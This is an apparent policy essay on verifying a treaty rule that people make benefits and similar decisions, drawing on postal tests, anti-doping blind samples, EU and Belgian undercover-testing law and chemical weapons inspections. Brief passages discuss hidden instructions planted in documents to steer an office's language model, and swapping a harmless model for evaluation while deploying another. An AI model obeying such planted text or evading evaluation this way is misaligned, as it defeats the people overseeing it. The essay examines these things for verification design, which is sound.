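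Fifteen blind samples a year can expose a laboratory that often makes errors, but would probably not expose one that makes them occasionally. A laboratory that handled one sample in five wrongly would have a 3.5% chance of completing the year's blind samples without an error (0.8¹⁵). With one error in a hundred samples, that chance would be 86% (0.99¹⁵).

WADA relies on the anti-doping organizations that normally send athletes' samples to a laboratory to mix the double-blind samples in with their own. Anne Danion, who manages WADA's work with laboratories, said in a statement published by the sports alliance AIMS that this requires a reliable group of these organizations, strict deadlines and a strict chain of custody (a record of everyone who handles a sample). Without that record, a laboratory could blame a wrong result on something that happened to the sample before it arrived.

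A laboratory can make two opposite mistakes. It can report a banned substance that is not there, which could end an innocent athlete's career, or it can miss one that is. When it has to measure a concentration, it can also be wrong by degrees. Organizers of laboratory tests commonly score such measurements with a z-score:

z = (reported value − accepted value) / σ

σ is the standard deviation that the organizers consider acceptable. Suppose a sample contains 10 nanograms of a substance per milliliter and σ is 1. A laboratory that reports 13.5 has a z-score of 3.5. Organizers usually treat anything above 3 or below −3 as unsatisfactory.

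WADA used generic statistical methods for years, according to *New statistical framework for interlaboratory evaluation of anti-doping testing results by WADA* (Meija, Possolo and colleagues, 2024). Barroso helped develop the new framework. In comments WADA (2019) received on a draft standard, the World Association of Anti-Doping Scientists asked the agency to review the sections on test samples and on how it evaluates laboratories' performance, and said that laboratories had repeatedly raised concerns about the standard. Testers and the laboratories they test may disagree about how much an error should count, even when the right answer is known.

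WADA has more power over its laboratories than the UPU's contractor has over postal operators, because it sets the standard, runs the tests, evaluates the results and grants the accreditation. This makes an independent appeal more important. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, a laboratory can appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport if WADA suspends or revokes its accreditation.

### An arrangement that a treaty could copy

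In both systems, members consent once to a series of tests and receive no notice of the disguised ones. Someone outside the tested organization supplies the tests, the scoring rules are set in advance, and members can contest the results. A treaty could apply the same arrangement to offices that have promised that people will make their decisions. If the host state permitted it, charities that help people apply for benefits could mix test claims in with real ones, as anti-doping organizations do with samples.

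The UPU also avoids false identities. Its senders and recipients are real people who exchange real letters and conceal only their purpose. A benefits office would be harder to test this way, because a real person with a real claim might gain or lose money as a result.

Members of both systems can benefit from being tested. Postal operators earn a bonus, and laboratories obtain accreditation. A benefits office would gain nothing comparable, and its caseworkers would lose time. The state would have to compensate the office or order it to cooperate, and might hesitate to do either if it suspected the office would fail.

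### Measuring a delivery and inferring a decision

The larger difference is that these tests measure the result of the work, so the tester doesn't need to know how the staff did it. The UPU knows when a letter reached the operator and when it reached the recipient. WADA knows what it put in a sample and can compare this with the laboratory's report.

A human-decision rule is about whether a person or software makes the decisions. If an office wrongly refuses five out of ten planted claims, the tester knows the number of errors but has to infer that software caused them. The office could reply that its caseworkers were tired or badly trained, and if that were true, it would have kept the rule. A postal operator that made the same excuse would still have delivered the letters late. To rule on the office's case, an appeals committee would need evidence from inside the office, such as records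 of what the software recommended and how long each caseworker had the file open.

A marker in a reply comes closest to the direct measurements in the other two systems. If AI were completely banned, a marker would be nearly as clear evidence of a violation as a banned substance in a urine sample. If the rules allowed AI drafting, the tester would still have to infer whether a person or the AI made the decision.

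A treaty could avoid the need to infer whether AI makes an office's decisions by regulating accuracy, which testers can measure. It could require offices to decide at least 90% of planted claims correctly, much as the UPU sets targets for punctual delivery. Scoring would be simple and disputes easier to settle. But this rule wouldn't ensure that people make the decisions. An office might pass by leaving them all to a good language model, and another might fail even though its caseworkers conscientiously read every file.

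## Belgian and European Union law on tests under a false identity

Postal operators and anti-doping laboratories consent to being tested, but an employer that discriminates or an office that breaks a rule requiring human decisions has little reason to. A legislature can let officials test such organizations without their consent, as Belgium and the European Union have done. Their laws specify when an official may use a false identity and who has to approve it.

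### Belgium's first two tests

Belgian labor inspectors normally have to identify themselves. *Social inspection goes "undercover"* (2018), by the law firm Eubelius, explains that since April 2018 inspectors have been able to pose as job applicants, employees or customers to look for discrimination. The idea came from finance, where Belgian officials could already pose as customers to check banks.

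At first, the law required inspectors to have a complaint or report about the employer, objective indications of discrimination, and support from data analysis. For example, a comparison of databases might show that a company systematically dismissed workers over 50. Eubelius read objective indications as sufficient on their own, but *Les tests de situation et la méthode du client-mystère* (Neven, Ringelheim and van der Plancke, 2022) explains that inspectors needed all three. A public prosecutor or a labor auditor (a prosecutor for labor law) also had to approve each test in writing, and inspectors could use a test only if they had no other way of getting the evidence.

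Very few tests followed. The Brussels Times' *'Mystery calls' unable to fight employment discrimination in Belgium* reports that four possible cases came up, two were approved, and neither of those two led to a recorded offense. According to Neven and colleagues, the federal inspectorate had carried out only two tests by January 2022, both in 2019. It had selected five more cases in 2020 but suspended them because of the pandemic. The Brussels region gave its own inspectors a similar power in 2017, for matters such as temporary employment agencies, and they carried out eight tests between 2018 and 2021.

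The employment minister's spokesperson blamed a lack of complaints. *Wetsvoorstel tot wijziging van het Sociaal Strafwetboek* (Kitir, 2020), a bill to loosen the conditions, cites an EU survey in which 80% of victims of discrimination did not know which body to report it to. Many victims never find out that an employer discriminated against them. The data analysis was also often impossible because no government database lists job applicants. Inspectors could test only for criminal offenses, which in employment meant intentional discrimination by race or gender, so they could not investigate an employer that turned away applicants for their age or a disability.

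The two tests without a recorded offense are weak evidence that Belgian employers treat applicants fairly. Suppose an inspector sends one matched pair of applications to an employer with the average callback rates from the Fortune 500 experiment, 25% and 23%. If the two outcomes are independent, there is a 58% chance (0.75 × 0.77) that neither applicant gets a callback, in which case the inspector learns almost nothing about whether the employer treats them equally.

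### The 2022 amendment

Belgium loosened the conditions in a law that took effect on 8 May 2022. *Proactive detection of discrimination on the labour market through mystery calls* (2022), by the law firm Claeys & Engels, explains that any one of the three grounds is now enough, although a complaint needs some supporting evidence. A prosecutor or labor auditor must still approve each test in writing.

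This change could let inspectors test many more employers. Suppose 1,000 employers discriminate, 50 of them draw a complaint, 100 show a suspicious pattern in the data, and complaints and patterns occur independently. Inspectors could test only 5 of these employers if they needed both a complaint and a pattern (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10), but 145 if either were enough (50 + 100 − 5).

The amendment also lets inspectors test for discrimination that is unlawful but not criminal, including discrimination by age or disability. Inspectors previously had to show that no other method would work, a requirement that some labor auditors interpreted very strictly. Under the amendment, they have to show only that they could not reasonably have obtained the evidence by other, proportionate means.

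Neven and colleagues think inspectors might now test an employer nobody has complained about, if a rigorous study has found a lot of discrimination in its sector. An official advisory council had reservations about such proactive tests and asked the government to clarify them. If a treaty adopted the same principle, a study of a whole industry, such as the proposed experiment with hidden text in résumés, could justify tests of individual employers in that industry.

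Requiring the prosecutor's approval remains controversial. Kitir's bill quotes an objection from the Minderhedenforum, a Flemish forum of minority organizations, that waiting for approval would seriously delay and complicate the tests. If an employer tells an applicant that someone else has just taken the job, an inspector has to apply quickly to check this. But inspectors interviewed by Neven and colleagues welcomed the approval because it protected them legally. A delay would do less harm when testing whether a benefits office follows a human-decision rule, because the office accepts claims all year. A prosecutor or judge could also approve a series of test claims at once.

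The counts of Belgian tests all end before the amendment took effect, so they cannot show whether it helped.

The government of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, plans to run correspondence audits from December 2026 to measure how employers respond to differences such as age and ethnic background (The Brussels Times, *Flanders rolls out standardised practical tests for labour market*). It will include the audits in its agreements with individual industries and use the same method for all of them, because earlier tests were too different to compare. It will publish results only by sector and keep information about individual companies inaccessible. The first results are expected by spring 2028.

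The Flemish program can therefore show where discrimination is common but cannot lead to penalties. A treaty body might begin the same way, since a host state would probably accept a figure for all its benefits offices more readily than an accusation against one of them.

### False names and forged documents

An official who tests an organization may have to break the law. In Belgium, publicly using a false name can be punished with a fine or eight days to three months in prison. Inventing a document may count as forgery if people rely on that kind of document as proof. Neven and colleagues think a fictitious résumé probably would not count as forgery, but a fictitious diploma might. The wage slip in the food-aid test would be closer to the diploma, because the office relies on it as proof of income.

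Forgery also requires an intent to deceive fraudulently or to harm. An inspector looking for discrimination presumably has neither intent, but could not be certain that a court would agree.

The 2018 law therefore exempted inspectors from punishment for an offense if a prosecutor had approved it in advance and it was absolutely necessary, proportionate, and no more serious than the offense under investigation. Discrimination usually carried between one month and one year in prison, while forgery by a public official could carry up to 15 years, so an inspector who forged a diploma might have had no protection. The legislature had copied the limit on seriousness from rules for police who investigate terrorism and other serious crimes, where the suspect's offense is likely to be the more serious one.

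The 2022 amendment removed the condition. It also provided that an inspector who meets the remaining conditions commits no offense, whereas before the inspector committed one but was not punished. Belgium's advisory council on social criminal law objected that this second change would make it harder for employers to claim compensation from the state for an unjustified test. Neven and colleagues disagree, because an act can be a civil wrong without being a crime.

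A treaty would need to protect its testers in a similar way, and should avoid the mistake Belgium originally made. Breaking a human-decision rule might bring only an administrative penalty, so forging almost any document would be a more serious offense than the violation the forgery was meant to expose.

Private testers in Belgium have no such exemption, and Neven and colleagues advise them to use their real names. A tester who uses a false name could be prosecuted for it, but a court may still accept the evidence, and the tester could win a discrimination case. Since the 2003 Antigone ruling, Belgian courts have excluded irregular evidence only on narrow grounds, such as when the irregularity makes the evidence unreliable or the trial unfair.

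Belgian civil law also shares the burden of proof in discrimination cases. Once the evidence suggests discrimination, the employer must show that there was none. A similar rule would help a verifier who uses planted cases, because wrong refusals only suggest that software made the decisions. The office would then have to produce records showing, for example, how long each caseworker had the file open. An office whose caseworkers did make the decisions would have trouble defending itself without such records, like the NeurIPS authors who had no drafts, so a treaty would have to require the records in advance.

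### Revealing a violation and provoking one

Belgian inspectors may reveal a violation but not induce one. Under Belgian criminal procedure, an officer, or anyone acting at an officer's request, provokes an offense by directly creating the offender's intention to commit it, by strengthening that intention, or by confirming it when the offender wanted to stop. The state cannot prosecute a provoked offense.

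In 2014, Belgium's Court of Cassation held that an officer may create an opportunity to commit an offense if the intention to commit it arises independently and the offender remains free to give up the plan. A fictitious job application easily meets this standard, because an employer can treat it like any other application.

Mystery shopping comes closer to provocation. An inspector might pose as a customer and ask an employment agency for workers who are not of foreign origin. Ordering the agency to discriminate would itself violate Belgian law. Neven and colleagues argue that a tester who only asks whether the agency is willing to discriminate has not given such an order.

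The same distinction would matter for a company that screens job applicants for employers and promises that a person reviews each application. A tester posing as an employer could ask whether the company would skip the review. If the tester offered to pay extra for skipping it, or insisted on an impossible deadline, the company could argue that it had agreed only because of the pressure.

A tester could also accidentally provoke a violation by sending too many claims. A small benefits office that suddenly received 400 might start approving whatever its software recommended. If the tester kept test claims to about 5% of the workload, as the Houston laboratory aimed to do, an office that handles 100 claims a week would receive five test claims a week, and sending twenty would take four weeks.

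A hidden marker probably does not provoke anything, because it has an effect only after someone has given the document to a language model. A hidden instruction to approve the claim is more doubtful, since it interferes with the decision itself. Planting a false recommendation in an office's software is also a borderline case, because the official can still reject the recommendation but the tester supplied it.

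### AI systems as products

Article 14(4)(j) of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) allows the authorities that monitor product safety to acquire samples "under a cover identity", inspect them and take them apart. If an official orders a toaster under an invented name, the seller doesn't know to send an unusually safe one.

The AI Act extends these powers to AI. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the current text of the provision, defines "product" for this purpose as any AI system that the Act covers. Authorities can investigate operators, including deployers, which are organizations that use an AI system under their own authority. They may also acquire samples remotely.

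It is less clear whether these powers allow an official to send an invented application to an organization that uses AI. This probably depends on how the organization uses AI.

If a company sells screening software, an official can subscribe in the name of an invented employer and run test résumés through it. This is close to buying an ordinary product, and the regulation very likely allows it. But the official would learn only how the software rates résumés, not whether real employers read the applications it rates badly.

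A lender's website might instead let anyone enter their details and get an immediate answer from an AI system. An official who enters invented details is using the system itself. The provision on remote sampling makes it easier to call this a sample, although the official has acquired only one answer and not the system.

The argument is weakest when an official tests a benefits office. The official sends in a fictitious claim and receives a letter, but nobody has sold or supplied a product. The official may not know whether the office uses an AI system, since the test is meant to find that out.

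The AI Act expressly includes deployers, many of which sell nothing, and this could support a broad reading of the sampling power. But the inclusion also makes sense if that power covers only software that officials can obtain, because authorities have other powers over deployers, such as demanding documents and inspecting offices without notice. A legislature that wanted officials to send fictitious claims to benefits offices would be wise to authorize this explicitly.

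Courts would be even harder to test, because Article 74 bars the authorities from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity, and a fictitious lawsuit might well do that. A treaty that reserved court judgments for people would probably need a different method of verification.

Unlike a human-decision rule, the AI Act does not generally reserve decisions for people, though it requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Officials also cannot yet enforce the parts of the Act that the EU has postponed. The rules on sampling may change too, because the Commission plans to update them through a European Product Act, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Announces 2030 Consumer Policy Strategy*.

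Regulation 2019/1020 protects the organizations that officials test. Authorities must act in proportion to the possible harm, and a member state may require a court to approve the use of a power. Before taking a measure against an organization, an authority must normally give it at least ten working days to respond. The authority must also state the exact grounds for the measure, so a tester who relied on planted cases might have to reveal them. The tester could not reuse those cases and would need new ones for each round, which adds to the cost. A member state may let its authorities reclaim their costs from organizations that broke the rules.

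If sampling leaves doubts, authorities can use Article 74, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give them full access to documentation and to the data used to develop the system. Authorities can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. To find out what a caseworker did with the system's advice, an inspector would still need the office's own records.

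### A request from one country to another

EU consumer protection rules come closer to what a treaty would need, because they cover services and oblige authorities to help each other across borders. *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) allows national authorities to make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary. The power applies to private and publicly owned traders, but only for violations of the consumer laws that the regulation lists. It would cover an airline or an online shop, but not a benefits office deciding who receives food aid.

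Suppose an online travel agency in Portugal advertises that a person decides every refund claim, but French customers complain that they receive long, detailed refusals within seconds, even at night. If the advertisement is false, it could be a misleading commercial practice, which EU consumer law prohibits.

The French authority must supply any necessary evidence that only it can obtain, so it collects the complaints and screenshots. It then fills in a standard form and sends it through an EU database to Portugal's single liaison office, which coordinates such requests and forwards this one to the right authority. If the two authorities cannot agree on a language, the French one writes in French, the Portuguese one replies in Portuguese, and each translates what it receives.

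Under Article 11, the Portuguese authority must investigate and reply within 30 days, unless the two authorities agree on a different period. It could buy ten cheap tickets under invented names, cancel them and claim refunds in letters that an attentive person would find convincing. It could also inspect the agency's offices and check whether anyone had opened the claims. The Portuguese authority may let French officials accompany its own.

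Thirty days may be enough for one batch of refund claims, but not for a test in which each claim depends on the reply to the previous one. The authorities would have to agree on more time for such a test.

If the investigation confirms the complaints, the French authority can ask for enforcement under Article 12. The Portuguese authority then has up to six months to stop the practice, or longer if it gives specific reasons. It can order the agency to change its advertisement, accept a binding promise from the agency, or impose a fine. It must report its measures and their effect through the database.

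The Portuguese authority can refuse the requests only on certain grounds.

| Ground for refusal | Request for information | Request for enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| The other authority does not need the information | Yes | No |
| The other authority does not accept the confidentiality rules | Yes | No |
| A criminal investigation or court case over the same violation has begun | Yes, in either country | Yes, in Portugal |
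| Portugal has already begun enforcement or reached a decision | No | Yes |
| Portugal has investigated and found no violation | No | Yes |
| The other authority has not supplied the necessary evidence | No | Yes |
| The trader has promised to stop and still has time to do so | No | Yes |

None of these grounds lets Portugal refuse merely because the agency is important to its economy. The regulation also requires authorities to act as though they were protecting consumers in their own country. But Portugal can end the matter by investigating and finding no violation, even if its investigation was lenient. It must explain any refusal to France and the Commission. If France disagrees, it can ask the Commission for an opinion, which does not bind Portugal.

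This system depends on trust between governments that share laws and courts. A treaty between rival states could not depend on such trust, so it would need other ways to get consent to tests and settle disputes about them.

If a practice affects consumers in several countries, their authorities can investigate together. They appoint a coordinator, try to carry out their inspections at the same time, and let the trader respond to their joint findings. Simultaneous tests would be useful against an organization with offices in several countries, because the first office to notice a fictitious claim could otherwise warn the rest. But the authorities have to act by consensus, so a reluctant one can delay the investigation. An authority may also decline to take part, for example if the practice has a negligible effect in its country.

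### The revision proposed in November 2026

The Commission proposed revising the consumer cooperation rules on 11 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), the Commission can currently coordinate national authorities but cannot enforce these rules itself. Under the proposal, it could investigate large cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to discuss the proposal, so the 2017 regulation remains in force.

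The Commission's maximum fine could be much higher than a national one. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that in cross-border cases, member states would have to allow national fines of at least 4% of a company's turnover in the countries concerned. For a company that earns €1 billion worldwide and €200 million in those countries, 4% would be €8 million, while the Commission could impose up to €60 million.

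A central investigator would also solve the problem of a host state that prefers to find no violation. In the travel agency example, the Commission would not have to depend on the Portuguese authority's conclusion. However, the Commission could step in only in very large cases. The 2017 regulation defines these as violations that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, which together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population.

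*Verbraucherschützer sollen Domains leichter löschen lassen können*, an article in the trade newsletter Domain Brief, reports that traders based outside the EU would have to appoint a representative there if they sell to EU consumers. A treaty body would similarly need someone in each country who must answer its questions after a test.

The underlying law also has to change before the Commission can enforce it directly. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly to companies, but the present ban on unfair commercial practices is a directive, which each member state writes into its own law. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the directive with a regulation. A treaty on human decisions would likewise have to either bind organizations directly or bind only states, as the standard on anonymous companies does.

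The Digital Fairness Act would also give consumers access to human customer service. Testers could check this fairly easily by contacting a company and trying to reach a person. But that person might have no power to change a decision that software had already made, so this duty would not require humans to make the decisions.

### Testers in American courts

In the United States, testers themselves can sometimes sue. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a property company told a Black tester that it had no apartments available, but offered one to a white tester. As Neven and colleagues recount, the company argued that the Black tester was not a victim because she was not really looking for a home. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law gave her a right to truthful information about housing, whatever her reason for asking. In *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023), the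 Court could have clarified how far this principle extends. Deborah Laufer, who has disabilities, had sued hundreds of hotels whose websites did not describe their accessibility, without planning to stay at them. She withdrew her claim, and the Court ended the case without deciding whether she had the right to sue. If an office falsely told a tester that a person had decided her case, she would therefore have the strongest argument if the law gave every applicant a right to a truthful answer.

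Fictitious online accounts raise a separate problem under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorization. Researchers wanted to invent job seekers and employers to test hiring websites for discrimination, but feared prosecution because the websites' terms of service prohibited false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court in Washington, D.C. concluded that violating such terms is not by itself a crime under the Act. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a website can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract. The ruling also would not protect someone who sent a forged wage slip to a benefits office, because false statements to government agencies can be crimes under other laws.

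## Chemical weapons inspections and what an AI treaty would have to permit

The political scientists who emailed company providers around the world did not need any government's permission. An official who sent the same emails would be acting for a state, and international law limits what a state may do on another state's territory.

A state can often apply its own laws to conduct abroad if it has a sufficient link to that conduct (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace*, 2024). The EU does this when it protects its residents' data against foreign companies. Enforcing a law abroad, however, normally requires the consent of the state where the enforcement takes place. In the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, an international court held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a specific rule permits it.

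### Whether a test request is an exercise of power

It is debatable whether an official who mails a fictitious claim to a foreign benefits office exercises power there. The official stays in their own country, compels nobody and sends something that any resident could send. But the official is also collecting evidence for a government, as an investigator would, about whether the office breaks a rule, and the office's staff have to spend time on the claim.

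Lawyers disagree about a similar question in cyberspace. The Tallinn Manual is a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. According to *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, most of the experts who wrote it do not think that installing malicious code in foreign computers violates international law. If sovereignty protects a state only against harmful effects, a letter to a benefits office can hardly violate it. But the chapter defends an older, stricter view that a state may forbid any official act another state performs on its territory without consent. On that view, even a harmless letter could be a violation.

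The Manual is stricter about law enforcement. *Data Extraterritoriality* quotes the Manual's Rule 11, which lists the foreign government's valid consent among the grounds on which a state may enforce its law abroad. Someone who tolerates a good deal of cyber intrusion might therefore still object to a test used to enforce a rule.

National practice gives little guidance. *Transnational Government Hacking* (2020) reports that Australia requires foreign consent before its investigators access data they know is abroad, even if they hold the device that connects to it. They may proceed without consent if they cannot reasonably find out where the data is. Someone testing a benefits office could not use that exception, because the office's location is known. Many other countries, including the United States, do not say publicly what their investigators may do.

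An official who only asks a foreign government office how it decides claims probably takes little legal risk, since diplomats ask such questions all the time. Filing claims with forged documents is much riskier. A treaty could make the tests clearly legal by having each state consent to them.

### Fraud, espionage and computer misuse

An agreement between governments does not automatically change the criminal law that a local prosecutor applies. Belgium, for example, had to exempt even its own inspectors from punishment.

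A claim for food aid backed by an invented wage slip looks like attempted fraud, because it asks for money on false evidence. Withdrawing the claim before any payment might not help, because the false statement can itself be a crime. Espionage laws differ between countries. Where they cover any information that someone secretly collects for a foreign government, collecting an ordinary letter from a benefits office might break them. Computer misuse laws matter most for markers, because these hidden instructions are meant to change what the office's software writes.

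The people who lend an address in the host state or pose as the applicant on the phone would probably be the first to face arrest, while the official who designs the test is fairly safe at home.

### Inspections at 12 hours' notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, shows how states can consent in advance to inspections they may not want. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out these inspections. Postal operators and anti-doping laboratories also consent in advance, but to routine tests, whereas a challenge inspection under the Convention begins with an accusation.

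Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection of any place under another member's jurisdiction. The accuser must explain its suspicion and supply the information behind it. Members should first try to settle the matter by asking questions, which the other state must answer within ten days, but they can demand an inspection without asking first.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable. The following limits apply if the host state has not declared the site as a chemical facility and disputes its boundaries.

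| Step | Time limit, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country |
|---|---|
| OPCW notifies the host state | at least 12 hours before |
| Host state starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after |
| Inspectors reach the site and watch the exits themselves | 36 hours after |
| Inspectors enter the site | 108 hours after |
| Inspection ends | 192 hours after |

The last figure comes from the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), a guide by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which hosts such inspections at private US sites. Inspectors can enter declared facilities about 27 hours after they arrive.

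With the minimum notice, a host state can therefore delay entry for five days. A chemical plant may struggle to remove every trace in that time, especially while inspectors watch the gates and take air and soil samples outside the fence. A benefits office could switch off its software in a minute and tell its caseworkers to read every file until the inspectors left. Watching the gates would not help, because an office can delete its records or send them elsewhere over the internet. This makes the replies to earlier test requests valuable, because the tester already holds them and the office cannot change them.

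Under an arrangement called managed access, the host state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains a listed substance. It can also limit inspectors to a set number of buildings, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is harmless. Inspectors may not keep irrelevant material, and the host state sees a draft of the report within 20 days of the inspection.

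An AI treaty could not copy this list, because logging off the computers in a benefits office would hide most of the evidence. The treaty could instead limit inspectors to the records of the test claims, which show what the software recommended and what the caseworker did. The applicants in those claims do not exist, so the inspectors would not need to see anyone's private data.

The treaty also guards against abusive requests. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection if three-quarters of its members (31) consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Because the inspection goes ahead by default, a few friends of the accused state cannot prevent it by abstaining. Afterward, the Council examines whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay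 some of the costs.

### Why no state has requested one

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no later request appears to be on record. Yet some members have distrusted others. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the treaty at Guantanamo Bay but has not asked for an inspection there.

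The OPCW offers a partial explanation. The negotiators designed the procedure for a different security environment, and states have since asked for other kinds of missions, in Syria, Britain, Ukraine and elsewhere. These missions dealt with the use or threatened use of toxic chemicals rather than suspicions that a country was secretly making them.

The design probably also discourages requests. An accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can say they cleared it, even though it had days to hide evidence. It can also demand an inspection in return.

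Inspection powers may also become harder to use if nobody uses them. Members must give inspectors visas valid for at least two years, but by May 2025 only 75% had done so, promised to or waived the requirement. Fifty-one members had not named the airports or other points where inspectors should enter, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. These gaps could delay an inspection that is supposed to start within hours.

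The lack of inspection requests suggests that an AI treaty should not rely entirely on a test that begins with an accusation, although the threat of an inspection may have deterred some violations. If each state sent a fixed number of test requests every year, no state would have to accuse another, and the testers would stay in practice.

### What proposed AI treaties would verify

Proposals for AI treaties mostly address how countries develop powerful AI, not who makes decisions in an office. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is fewer than some widely available models needed, and restrict research that leads toward AI far more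 capable than people.

Members would verify compliance with the draft treaty mainly by finding and monitoring AI chips. Challenge inspections would be one way to find them. Interviews and whistleblowers would help detect forbidden research. The draft keeps current AI applications available and permits groups of chips equivalent to at most 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored facilities. A benefits office could probably use an existing model to decide claims within these limits.

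Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cover the deployment of AI as well as its development, but only where it takes thousands of chips for several months. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data center uses;
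- whistleblower programs;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

None of these layers consists of test requests, although an intelligence agency might send some. The three that depend on people would work for a human-decision rule, since a caseworker could report that nobody in the office reads the files. The three that depend on hardware would help much less, because a sensor might show that a model had processed a claim but not whether a caseworker then thought about the result.

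*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) organizes its catalog around the goals of locating AI chips, ruling out large training runs and making sure that safety evaluations are authentic. A state could get around the third by submitting a harmless model for evaluation and deploying another, much as an office could give recognizable test claims to its most careful caseworker. Inspectors can check that the evaluated and deployed models have the same code and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior), but they have no comparable way to check that caseworkers give test claims and ordinary claims the same attention.

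The catalog also suggests designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. Such a system might refuse to decide a claim that a treaty reserves for people, but an office could get around this by describing the task as drafting a letter. Scher and Thiergart also expect the approach to become much harder as systems grow more capable.

Each proposal relies on the fact that training powerful AI requires expensive, specialized chips that inspectors can count. A treaty on human decisions would need its own methods, because nobody can count the decisions that people have stopped making.

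### Permissions that the cases suggest

No treaty provides for test requests of this kind. The following terms are inferences from the cases, and negotiators might find better ones.

**Immunity for testers.** The Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification* give inspectors much the same immunity as diplomats. The immunity lasts from their arrival in the host state until they leave, and after that it still covers what they did in their work. A tester who sends claims from abroad never enters the host state, so an AI treaty would have to attach immunity to the test instead. It should also cover local helpers and let the head of the treaty organization waive immunity if someone abuses it, as the chemical treaty does.

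**Lawful false identities.** The host state would have to issue the testers' invented applicants identity numbers that pass its own checks, and exempt the matching documents from its forgery laws. The government could then tell its offices which numbers belong to testers. To detect this, testers could also recruit real residents to submit truthful claims of similar difficulty. If an office handled the invented applicants' claims much better than the real ones, somebody had probably warned it.

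**Equal annual quotas.** Each state could send every other state the same number of test requests a year. A limit for each office, such as the 5% of workload that the Houston laboratory aimed for, would keep the tests from disrupting ordinary work.

Before sending anything, the testing party would register its full plan in secret with a neutral body, including the claims, the right answers and the number of errors that will count as suspicious. The body would check the plan and publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a word. After the test, everyone could confirm that the testing party had not changed the plan to fit the replies. The plan should contain some random text, because otherwise the host state could guess likely plans and compare their fingerprints with the published one. Registration would also separate tests from crimes, since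 an unregistered claim would have no immunity.

**Exempt institutions.** A fictitious emergency call could send an ambulance away from someone who is dying. The treaty should exempt emergency services from testing, as well as courts and competitions for a small number of jobs or university places. Exempting courts would leave sentencing untested, though it is among the decisions that people most want humans to make. Verifiers would have to study court decisions and records instead.

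The testing party could pay for the staff time it uses and withdraw each claim before the office pays it. It would keep only the data it needs to judge the result and delete any real person's data that an office sends by mistake.

The host state should be able to respond before anyone publishes a finding. A suspicious result could automatically lead to an inspection unless three-quarters of the treaty's council vote to stop it. That way, no government would have to make an accusation.

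False alarms would be few enough to inspect. Suppose that 20 states each test 20 offices a year, send each office 20 claims, and flag any office that wrongly refuses seven or more. Even if all 400 offices keep the rule, about one a year will be flagged by chance (400 × 0.24%), which is too many to announce every flag as a violation.

### An example from registration to finding

Suppose Canada tests benefits offices in Chile. As in the food-aid test, each claim includes an employer's letter that explains a high wage slip. In January, caseworkers from both countries judge a set of draft claims without software and wrongly refuse about one in ten. The testers also know that common decision software wrongly refuses about half of the same drafts.

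On 1 March, Canada registers its plan. It has drawn 20 Chilean offices at random and will send each one 20 claims, which uses up its quota of 400. Seven or more wrong refusals will count as suspicious. The neutral body checks that none of the offices is exempt and publishes the fingerprint. In April, it sends each office five claims a week. At an hour per claim and $40 an hour, Canada owes Chile $16,000.

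By June, 19 of the offices have each wrongly refused between zero and five of their claims, and the remaining office has wrongly refused 11. If its caseworkers were as accurate as those in January, the chance of this many wrongful refusals would be less than one in a million. But they may be less accurate, which the treaty does not forbid.

The neutral body first secures the evidence. All offices under the treaty keep a log of what their software recommended, which documents each caseworker opened, and for how long. They send the body a fingerprint of the log every evening, so the body can tell if anyone changes the log later. Chile then has ten days to explain the result. The office replies that several caseworkers are new and misunderstood the employers' letters.

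Inspectors visit, compare the log with the fingerprints, and read only the entries for the twenty test claims. The software had recommended refusing the same 11 claims and approving the other nine, and the caseworkers followed it every time. Even officials who accept 40% of wrong recommendations, judging each claim separately, would accept all 11 wrong refusals only about once in 24,000 tests (0.4¹¹). According to the log, the caseworkers had opened the employer's letter in only three of the twenty files, so they could not have misunderstood the other 17 letters.

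The inspectors conclude that the office routinely approves what its software recommends. Chile comments on the draft report, and the final version goes to all members. The finding of a violation applies only to that office, not to the country as a whole. With one violation among 20 randomly chosen offices, the true share of Chilean offices in violation could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter, at 95% confidence.

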